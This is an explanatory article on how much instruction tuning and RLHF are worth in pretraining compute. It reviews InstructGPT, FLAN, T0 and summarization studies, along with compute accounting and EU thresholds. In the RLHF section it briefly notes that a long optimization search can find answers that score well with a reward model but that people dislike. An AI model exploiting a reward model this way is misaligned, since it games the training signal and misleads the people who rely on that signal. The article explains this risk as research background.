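# The Compute-Equivalent Value of Instruction Tuning and RLHF for Language Models

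## Base models, tuned models and the compute-equivalent gain

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually build them in two stages. The first, pretraining, is long and expensive. The network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and the result is a base model. A much shorter stage then trains the base model on instructions, human judgements of answers, or both, to produce a tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a tuned model from OpenAI, to those of the base model GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The compute-equivalent gain,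 or CEG, is how many times more pretraining computation a base model would have needed to score as well as the tuned model. Researchers have estimated it from raters' preferences and from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the two methods may not agree.

### What a base model does with a request

Pretraining teaches a network which text tends to come next. GPT-3's training text was mostly filtered web pages, plus two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. Given a request, the base model produces a likely continuation, which may not be an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, attributes GPT-3's unhelpful outputs partly to this difference between predicting web text and doing what a user wants.

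OpenAI's post gave the example prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT's answer began with people going to the Moon and taking pictures. GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation, since a line that reads like an exercise often appears in a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, made the same point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), comparing the output to a guess at the pattern of a random web page.

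Ouyang and colleagues gave other examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the failure, and they noted that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. So GPT-3 fails this way only some of the time, and the prompt can greatly affect how often.

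*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, measured how much a base model's scores depend on the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, described in ordinary language. A few-shot prompt also contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. Neither setting changes the network's parameters. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% few-shot. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% with examples in fill-in-the-blank form. The examples show that the answer must be a single final word; without them, a base model also assigns probability to longer continuations. The compute-equivalent gain from tuning can therefore be much larger when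 measured against a zero-shot base model than against the same model few-shot, so an estimate is hard to interpret unless it specifies which baseline it uses.

### Instruction tuning and RLHF

Instruction tuning continues a model's training on instructions paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. For the Moon prompt, a contractor would write a few simple sentences about astronauts, and training would raise the probability of each token in those sentences when they follow that prompt. Other groups have built their pairs by adding a written instruction to each task in existing academic datasets.

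Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ouyang and colleagues ran it, starts from a model tuned on such demonstrations. Contractors then ranked between 4 and 9 machine-written answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of 9 answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The training ties that number to the raters' choices by the formula

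probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to a simple account of the Moon landing and −0.5 to a list of further requests. The difference of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a rater picks the account. If raters pick it more often than that, training widens the gap between the two rewards.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The tuned model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The trouble is that the reward model only approximates the raters, and a long enough search can turn up text that scores well and that people would dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximize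 was

r(x, y) − β × log(p_new(y | x) / p_start(y | x))

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities of the answer under the model in training and under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that is equally probable under both costs nothing. One that has become 100 times more probable costs 4.6β, and has to earn that back in reward. OpenAI also mixed some pretraining text into this step, because the models otherwise lost ground on several benchmarks.

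Raters compared the finished models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer to another model's. Ouyang and colleagues measured every model against a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with instruction tuning alone, because its performance was near the middle of the group. A model that performs as well as this baseline has a win rate of 50%. Win rates of 40% and 20% against the baseline are enough to rank two models, but only a direct comparison can show how often raters would prefer one to the other.

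### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the usual kind of language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Brown and colleagues explained the 6. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token when the network makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which brings two operations to six. They left out the attention operation, which relates the tokens of a text to one another and typically accounts for less than 10% of the total in models like these.

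GPT-3 comes in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens. Because the token count D is the same for every model, it cancels from any ratio of their training compute. The largest model took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train and the 1.3-billion-parameter model took 2.38 × 10²¹, a ratio of 132, which is also the ratio of their exact parameter counts.

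This shortcut fails badly when the models come from different families. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to several examples, including an unnamed language model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-3 took less compute, although it has about 100 times as many parameters. In the same list, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute than one with 3.8 billion. Developers now train small models on far more text than they did in 2020, so readers can infer almost nothing about compute from a headline such as "matches a model 100 times its size" unless both models had the same amount of training text.

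### The definition of the CEG

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the CEG as a common currency. They wanted to compare techniques as different as teaching a model to use a calculator and tuning it on human feedback. The original papers reported gains on different tests in different units, and five points on one benchmark may mean more than five points on another. Their definition runs as follows:

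1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the technique would reach p*.
4. The CEG is C′ / C.

The definition assumes compute-optimal training, which balances model size and amount of training text to get the best score from a given amount of compute. The GPT-3 models were not trained this way. By a rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, the optimal amount of text for the largest GPT-3 model's training compute is about 1.1 trillion tokens, well over three times what OpenAI used.

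A CEG also applies only to one test, one family of models and one scale. Davidson and colleagues caution that a CEG of 5 on some benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines its multiplier in the other direction, as the factor by which a better method can cut compute and still match the older method. The two definitions give the same number only if the gain is the same at every scale.

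Neither C nor C′ includes the compute used for tuning. For InstructGPT this hardly matters. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) for the supervised training of the 175-billion-parameter model and 60 for the reinforcement learning, which are 0.1% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues arrived at a lower total of about 0.3%, probably because they counted only the tokens in the demonstrations and in the model's practice answers, not the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in. The compute used to pretrain the reward model is easier to overlook. OpenAI used a reward model of about 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT, so the 1.3-billion-parameter version was trained using a reward model whose pretraining had taken about five times as much compute as its own.

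### Two ways to estimate it

C′ is hard to measure because few developers will train several large base models just to find it. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and used two methods to estimate the CEG from published scores. In an invented example that illustrates both methods, a developer trains three base models on 300 billion tokens each, tunes the smallest, and tests all four models on the same zero-shot benchmark.

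| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, base | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 30% |
| 10 billion parameters, base | 1.8 × 10²² | 40% |
| 100 billion parameters, base | 1.8 × 10²³ | 50% |
| 1 billion parameters, tuned | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 43% |

The simpler method gives a lower bound. The small tuned model beats a base model trained with ten times its compute, so the CEG is greater than 10. This method assumes only that base models improve with compute, not that the curve between the data points has a particular shape. The bound is coarse, because it would be the same whether the tuned model scored 41% or 49%. If the tuned model had scored 60%, above every base model in the table, the bound would be 100 however large the true CEG was. The multiplier usually quoted for InstructGPT, more than 130, is a lower bound of this kind.

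When a paper has several such pairs on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally keep the one with the highest ratio. This is sensible if every pair bounds the same quantity, but if the gain varies with model size, the rule selects the comparison that makes the gain look largest.

The other method is interpolation. It plots the base models' scores against the logarithm of their compute, fits a straight line, and reads off the compute at which the line reaches the tuned model's score. In the example each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. Tuning added 13 points, which is worth 1.3 tenfold steps:

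CEG = 10^(13/10) ≈ 20

This estimate is more precise than the bound but also more fragile, because the slope of the line is in the exponent. If the base models had gained only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 13 points would give 10^(13/5), or about 400. The tuned model would then score above the largest base model, where there are no data to support the line, so it would be safer to say only "more than 100". Davidson and colleagues say the method needs base models of at least three sizes and a good fit, though they sometimes used it with less. For one technique for checking mathematical solutions, they had only two data points. Using 200 times the compute had raised the score by 20 points, so they estimated that the technique's 8-point gain was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

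Both methods also work with win rates in place of benchmark scores, as long as every model faces the same opponent on the same prompts.

### Who uses the number

Forecasters want the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) because it expresses the several sources of AI progress in one unit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies the CEG to changes in how developers pretrain models, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses it to separate advances that help mainly at large scale from those that help at any scale. The CEG also matters to regulators, because some of their rules depend on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model which generates language is general-purpose. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally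 takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. InstructGPT's tuning used less than 2%. If such tuning is worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining, these rules will not account for most of its effect. In 2025, writers from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind raised the broader concern that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the Act, but newer kinds of post-training add more capability per operation. They would still keep compute thresholds to identify which models deserve scrutiny. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, in which protective measures start before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level, to allow for whatever later tuning adds.

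## The case that human feedback outweighs a hundredfold increase in size

The case for tuning over size comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT. They concluded that a little RLHF had done more to make their models helpful than a 100-fold increase in size would, and that tuning existing models was for now a better investment than training larger ones. They limited this conclusion to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers make. People use language models to get requests answered, so the most direct test is to collect real requests, have models of different sizes answer them, and ask people which answers are better. When OpenAI did this, its smallest tuned model beat its largest base model. In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on the API, its paid service for developers.

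### How OpenAI ran the comparison

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI favoured people whose judgements matched its researchers', with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The same group then wrote the demonstrations, ranked answers for the reward model and judged the finished models.

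The prompts came from two sources, in proportions that changed as training went on:

| Stage of training | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers had rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so contractors had to write the first ones. OpenAI then trained an early model on demonstrations, and customers tried it on a web page called the Playground. Their prompts supplied most of the later data. Nearly half were requests for a piece of writing. In one example, which the researchers made up to resemble the real prompts, a user requests a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Open questions (12%) and brainstorming (11%) were the next largest groups.

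The test set had 3,196 prompts, all from customers outside the training data. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 at three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. At each size it tested GPT-3 itself, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a version with supervised tuning only, and versions with RLHF. A contractor saw several answers to the same prompt, scored each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them. OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons.

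While collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluation, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, so the evaluation criteria did not exactly match the training criteria.

### What the raters preferred

GPT-3 performed worst on its own, better with a good few-shot prompt, better still with supervised tuning, and best with RLHF. Each model was compared with the 175-billion-parameter model that had supervised tuning alone, and the largest InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time (±2 points). In direct comparisons with GPT-3 of the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. Two contractors judging the same answers agreed about 73% of the time, so the 85% rate suggests that most of the comparisons with plain GPT-3 were not close.

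In a well-known result, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a higher win rate than GPT-3 with 175 billion, which is where the lower bound of 130 comes from. The two share an architecture and a pretraining method, so apart from size they differ only in the tuning. It is harder to tell how far ahead the small model was, because Ouyang and colleagues plotted its win rate on a chart, and the direct comparisons for which they reported percentages were all between models with 175 billion parameters.

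The kind of tuning data also mattered. OpenAI's researchers tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, two public collections that turn academic datasets into instructions. These copies won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the common opponent, even though it had learned from only about 13,000 demonstrations, written with users in mind. InstructGPT beat them directly 78% and 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues think the main reasons are that the public collections lack variety and consist mostly of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks make up only about 18% of what customers ask for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming make up about 57%.

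### Checks on the raters and the prompts

The 40 or so contractors who supplied the training signal also judged the results, so the models might have learned their particular tastes. To check this, OpenAI hired a separate set of raters who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77% against 73%).

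The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted contractors' choices 72.4% of the time for the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of the time for the group left out. So most of what a reward model learns about one group of contractors applies to another. But this is weaker evidence about the general public, because the new raters came from the same two companies.

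The prompts might have favoured InstructGPT too. Customers had written them for a model that follows instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues thought this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these set up a text for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off after Alfred and Theo. The user wants a plausible continuation in these cases, so a base model should be at its best. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is good evidence that GPT-3 did not lose only because it failed to recognise requests as requests.

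Raters also recorded specific faults, as well as overall preferences. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summarizing a document or answering questions about it, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21% of the time. A more pleasant tone would not explain this drop unless it also fooled the people checking for made-up information. Both percentages pool the three model sizes, so they support the claim that tuning improves answers but don't show whether the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT made up less than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

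### Evidence from summaries

Several of the same researchers had already tried human feedback on a single task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. They trained GPT-3-style models to imitate these summaries. Then they collected about 65,000 human judgements of which of two summaries was better, and used them for RLHF on models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

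Raters compared each model's summaries with those written by the original posters. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model with feedback did even better. About a third of its lead came from writing longer summaries than the supervised model, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred its summaries to the original posters' about 65% of the time.

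This comparison is useful because even the supervised summarizers had been trained on the task, whereas GPT-3 can lose to InstructGPT by continuing a prompt it should have answered. Human feedback still outweighed a tenfold difference in size. But that ratio is much smaller than a hundred, and it measures the gain over supervised tuning, so it is not strictly a CEG.

There is also reason to expect supervised models to get stuck, because they learn to imitate the posters, and a perfect imitation would win only about half of its comparisons with them. Even a very large supervised model might therefore not reach 61%. A model that learns from comparisons isn't limited to imitation and can overtake the posters. A supporter of feedback can fairly argue that no amount of pretraining makes up for training towards the wrong goal. But in that case, a compute ratio is a poor way to express the gain.

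Without any further training, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size tuned on news summaries, though its summaries were about half as long. So it had learned something about summarizing that was not specific to Reddit. However, the researchers could not afford to test the obvious alternative of spending the same human effort on high-quality demonstrations. Part of the advantage over supervised tuning may therefore come from the quality of the human data and not from RLHF as a method.

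Researchers at Stanford and Columbia later found an even larger size ratio. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, took 100 articles from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories and 100 from a collection of BBC stories. Three crowdworkers rated each summary. They marked it as faithful to the article or not, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The zero-shot averages were as follows, with the CNN and Daily Mail figure before the BBC one:

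| Model | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 0.29 / 0.26 | 1.92 / 2.03 | 1.84 / 1.90 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.29 / 0.77 | 1.77 / 3.16 | 1.93 / 3.39 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.76 / 0.80 | 2.65 / 2.78 | 3.50 / 3.52 |
| InstructGPT, 350 million | 0.88 / 0.81 | 4.02 / 3.90 | 4.26 / 3.87 |
| InstructGPT, 6.7 billion | 0.97 / 0.96 | 4.24 / 4.27 | 4.59 / 4.34 |
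| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 0.99 / 0.97 | 4.15 / 4.41 | 4.60 / 4.28 |

The smallest tuned model matches or beats the largest base model, which is 500 times its size, in every column. This sets a higher lower bound on the value of tuning than InstructGPT's own evaluation could.

A precise multiplier from interpolation would mean little here. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, going from the smallest to the largest GPT-3 took 500 times the compute and added 0.73 points of coherence, while tuning the smallest model added 2.10. The formula then gives 500^(2.10/0.73), or about 60 million. That number isn't credible, because base models given only an instruction improve so slowly with size at this task that nearly any gain becomes an enormous multiplier. Zhang and colleagues observed that even the largest GPT-3 often ignored the instruction. After summarizing an article about a Hermès handbag,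 for instance, it added a question asking for the article's main idea. With five example summaries in the prompt, its ratings on the CNN and Daily Mail articles rose to about the level of the smallest tuned model.

It is also unclear exactly how OpenAI trained these tuned models. Zhang and colleagues used them through the API and inferred their sizes and training from their names. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post based on OpenAI's model index, OpenAI trained the largest one on the same human feedback data, using a method similar but not identical to RLHF. The index gave no information about the smallest. The study is therefore better evidence for tuning on human data in general than for reinforcement learning in particular.

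*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared 19 more recent small models and found that instruction tuning made little difference to their performance, except in the Llama 3.2 family. The untuned versions were often more factually consistent. The paper does not explain why its results differ from the earlier work, but the difference suggests that the ratio of 500 depends heavily on how badly GPT-3 handled a bare instruction.

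### What the tuning cost

If the gain is worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the price was remarkably low. By OpenAI's figures, the RLHF run for the 175-billion-parameter model took 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues put the total cost of tuning lower still, at 0.31%. They reached it by counting tokens, on the assumption that every example filled GPT-3's 2,048-token context window:

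- For supervised tuning, 13,000 demonstrations × 16 passes × 2,048 tokens comes to 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of the 300 billion used in pretraining.
- For reinforcement learning, 256,000 practice answers × 2,048 tokens comes to 524 million tokens, or 0.17%.

They also checked the reward model's training and found it too small to matter.

The supervised figure agrees with OpenAI's own, so the discrepancy is all in the reinforcement learning. The pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in can account for it. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every practice answer. If each of those also filled the context window, they add 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. Adding the 0.17% for the practice answers gives about 1.6%, which is what OpenAI reported. The higher figure is right for InstructGPT as OpenAI built it, while the lower one is closer to the compute used by RLHF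 without the added text, which produced a model that raters liked about equally well.

Neither figure includes the contractors' work. Ouyang and colleagues said that collecting the data and running all the training, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they gave no amount. In earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues reported thousands of hours of labelling, and about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

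The accounting is less favourable for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the model behind the hundredfold claim. Pretraining its reward model took about five times as much compute as pretraining the model itself. Including that compute multiplies the small model's total by six, so GPT-3 used about 22 times as much compute rather than 132 times. This probably overstates the small model's compute, because OpenAI used one reward model for all three sizes and could have used it for others. Still, a developer who wanted only the small model and had no larger one to start from could not have repeated the result for 1.6% extra compute.

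### From 130 to 3,900

Davidson and colleagues list a much larger CEG for InstructGPT at following instructions, of more than 3,900. They derived it from the same chart of win rates by treating supervised tuning and RLHF as separate improvements. Supervised tuning improved on GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt by more than a 30-fold increase in size did, which corresponds to the step from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters. RLHF improved on supervised tuning by more than a 130-fold increase did, the step from 1.3 billion to 175 billion. Multiplying the two gives

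30 × 130 = 3,900

The factor of 130 means that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT is at least equal to a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised tuning. The factor of 30 means that this larger model is equal to a base model with about 5 trillion parameters, but nobody tested a base model of that size. The largest ratio the data can show is 175/1.3, or about 135 (132 by the exact parameter counts). Any larger ratio assumes that supervised tuning helps a 175-billion-parameter model by the same factor as it helps a 6-billion-parameter one.

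Training a 5-trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, like the rest of the GPT-3 family, would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By Davidson and colleagues' rule of thumb for optimal training, a developer with that much compute would do better to train a model with about 250 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. That model would presumably be better than the 5-trillion-parameter one, so a comparison with optimally trained base models would give a lower CEG.

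The paper's arithmetic is also inconsistent. The main text and summary table give 3,900, but a footnote to the calculation has 4 × 130 = 520. A factor of 4 is roughly the increase from 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters, so the footnote may be left over from a version that compared a different pair of models. Even 520 is much larger than any pair of models in the data can support.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate that the few-shot prompt alone improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Including that factor would raise the total from 3,900 to over 500,000. They did not include it, and elsewhere in the paper they suspect that the CEG of several techniques together is much lower than the product of their separate CEGs. That doubt applies to the 3,900 as well, so the defensible figure from InstructGPT's human evaluation is "more than 130".

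Davidson and colleagues call the win rate an overly optimistic metric because the reinforcement learning optimized for exactly what it measures, the raters' preference. This slightly overstates the match, since InstructGPT trained against a reward model that only approximates the raters, and OpenAI changed its instructions to them before the final evaluation. But the reward model had learned from the same contractors judging the same kind of prompt, and GPT-3 had no comparable training.

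A defender of the hundredfold claim can reply that these models are meant to satisfy the person who asked, so there is nothing suspect about training them to do it. That reply seems right if the multiplier is about how useful the answers are to people like OpenAI's customers. But the figure of 130 doesn't measure how much a model knows or how well it reasons. Davidson and colleagues found little or no improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT on most of the academic benchmarks that Ouyang and colleagues also ran.

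## The case from zero-shot benchmarks: FLAN, T0 and Flan-PaLM

Other tuned models have gained far more on academic benchmarks than InstructGPT did, and some have beaten base models many times their size. Benchmark questions have right answers, so a model can't raise its score by sounding agreeable. The researchers also tested the models on types of task they had left out of the tuning data. If tuning still outweighs a large increase in size, its value isn't limited to pleasing raters. The main evidence comes from Google's FLAN (2021) and its successors Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM (2022), and from T0 (2021), a model from the open research project BigScience. The published claims are mostly about parameter counts, and converting them into compute changes them a good deal.

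### From datasets to instructions

Researchers had built many labelled datasets for testing language software. In natural language inference, for example, each item is a pair of sentences with a label for whether the first implies the second. A template turns the pair into a request. One T0 template reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with yes, maybe and no as the possible answers. If the premise is "The ferry sank in 1994" and the hypothesis is "A ship sank", the right answer is yes. Nobody has to write the answers because the labels already exist, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to write answers for InstructGPT.

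Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers in the prompt.

To test the model on unfamiliar types of task, the FLAN researchers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task type. Before testing on natural language inference, they tuned a copy of the model on every other cluster except paraphrase detection, which seemed too similar. FLAN is therefore a set of models, one for each cluster tested.

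Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, built T0 in much the same way but tested a single model on four held-out types of task: inference, sentence completion, coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They also excluded every dataset OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3. Thirty-six volunteers at 24 institutions wrote the templates and were free to be inventive.

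The boundary between task types is partly a matter of judgement. Sanh's group kept paraphrase detection in the training data. They argued that inference runs in one direction while paraphrase runs in both, and that earlier work had found training on paraphrases made a model worse at inference.

### FLAN against GPT-3 and against its own base model

FLAN's base model is LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 674 billion training tokens for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, so tuning added about 0.04% more tokens.

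Wei and colleagues reported that zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and that it beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts they chose the template that did best on separate development data. This is often cited as a win for a smaller model, but FLAN is only about a fifth smaller than GPT-3, and its base model took more compute to train. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP for LaMDA and 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3. The lower-bound method then gives

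CEG > 3.14 / 5.54 ≈ 0.57

which is no evidence that tuning is worth any extra compute at all.

The comparison with LaMDA-PT itself is more informative, because only the tuning and the prompts differ. These are zero-shot accuracies in per cent, with FLAN's averaged over its templates:

| Dataset | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 41.8 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 21.9 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
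| Story Cloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 92.2 | 83.2 |
| RTE (inference) | 73.3 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 76.4 | 79.5 | 68.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 81.0 | 80.2 | 60.5 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 57.0 | 56.4 | 78.9 |

FLAN beat GPT-3 by 20 points on BoolQ, but its base model, LaMDA-PT, had already done so without tuning. LaMDA-PT also beat GPT-3 on RTE and ARC-easy. At least on these datasets, some of FLAN's 20 wins over GPT-3 therefore come from a better base model.

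On OpenBookQA and TriviaQA, by contrast, the model scored clearly below GPT-3 before tuning and above it afterward. But the untuned model, LaMDA-PT, used prompts that OpenAI had optimized for GPT-3, and it often did far better with examples. On French-to-English translation, LaMDA-PT scored 7.2 zero-shot and 34.7 with five examples, while FLAN scored 35.5 zero-shot, on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations.

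This comparison doesn't give a compute multiplier either. The 137-billion-parameter model was the largest LaMDA, so the family has no bigger base model to compare with FLAN.

### Where tuning did not help, and what made it work

FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets. Wei and colleagues pointed out that these tasks involve finishing a sentence or paragraph, which the model already learns to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds little. If that explanation is right, tuning helps most where the base model would otherwise misinterpret the request.

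*OPT-IML* (Iyer et al., 2022) reported a better result with a larger set of about 1,500 tuning tasks. The researchers tuned OPT, Meta's open family of base models, and tested it on 15 of FLAN's tasks, including Winogrande. Tuning improved performance on all 15, at both 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. FLAN's failures may therefore have been specific to its recipe, although the researchers warned that the two studies differed in too many other ways to attribute the better result to the extra tasks.

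Wei's group ran two ablations, experiments that remove or reduce one ingredient at a time. In the first, they held out inference, commonsense reasoning and question answering without a source text, and added the other seven task clusters to the tuning data one by one. Average scores on the held-out tasks rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off by the seventh. In the second, using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised scores by almost 10% on average, but extra templates for the same datasets made almost no difference.

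The other ablation removed the instructions. If FLAN had improved only because it had practised many tasks, bare inputs and outputs should have worked as well. The averages cover inference, reading comprehension, question answering and translation:

| Prompts during tuning | Prompts at test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Input only | Instructions | 37.3 |
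| Name of the dataset | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Name of the dataset | Name of the dataset | 47.0 |

The last row is the fairest test of tuning without instructions, since the format was the same in tuning and at test. The model still scored 8 points lower than with instruction tuning. Only on inference did dataset names do better than instructions (60.2 against 56.2), largely because of one dataset with only 56 test items.

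These results come from large models. At 8 billion parameters and below, FLAN's tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks, whereas T0's tuning raised them at both 3 billion and 11 billion.

### T0 against GPT-3, dataset by dataset

T0 is a much better candidate for a small model that beats a large one. It has 11 billion parameters and starts from T5, an older Google model. Sanh and colleagues reported that it matched or exceeded GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets despite being about 16 times smaller. The table shows ten of these datasets. It omits the first of three rounds of ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference test; T0 also beat GPT-3 on that round. The figures for T0 and its base model are medians over all the templates for a dataset, while the GPT-3 figures are those Brown and colleagues published for a single prompt.

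| Dataset | Guessing | Base T5 | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 50.0 | 51.8 | 81.2 | 63.5 |
| CB (inference) | 33.3 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| ANLI, round 2 (inference) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 39.4 | 35.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 (inference) | 33.3 | 33.8 | 42.4 | 34.5 |
| Story Cloze (completion) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 83.2 |
| COPA (completion) | 50.0 | 55.0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 25.0 | 27.7 | 33.7 | 78.9 |
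| WSC (coreference) | 50.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 65.4 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.0 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 70.2 |
| WiC (word senses) | 50.0 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 0.0 |

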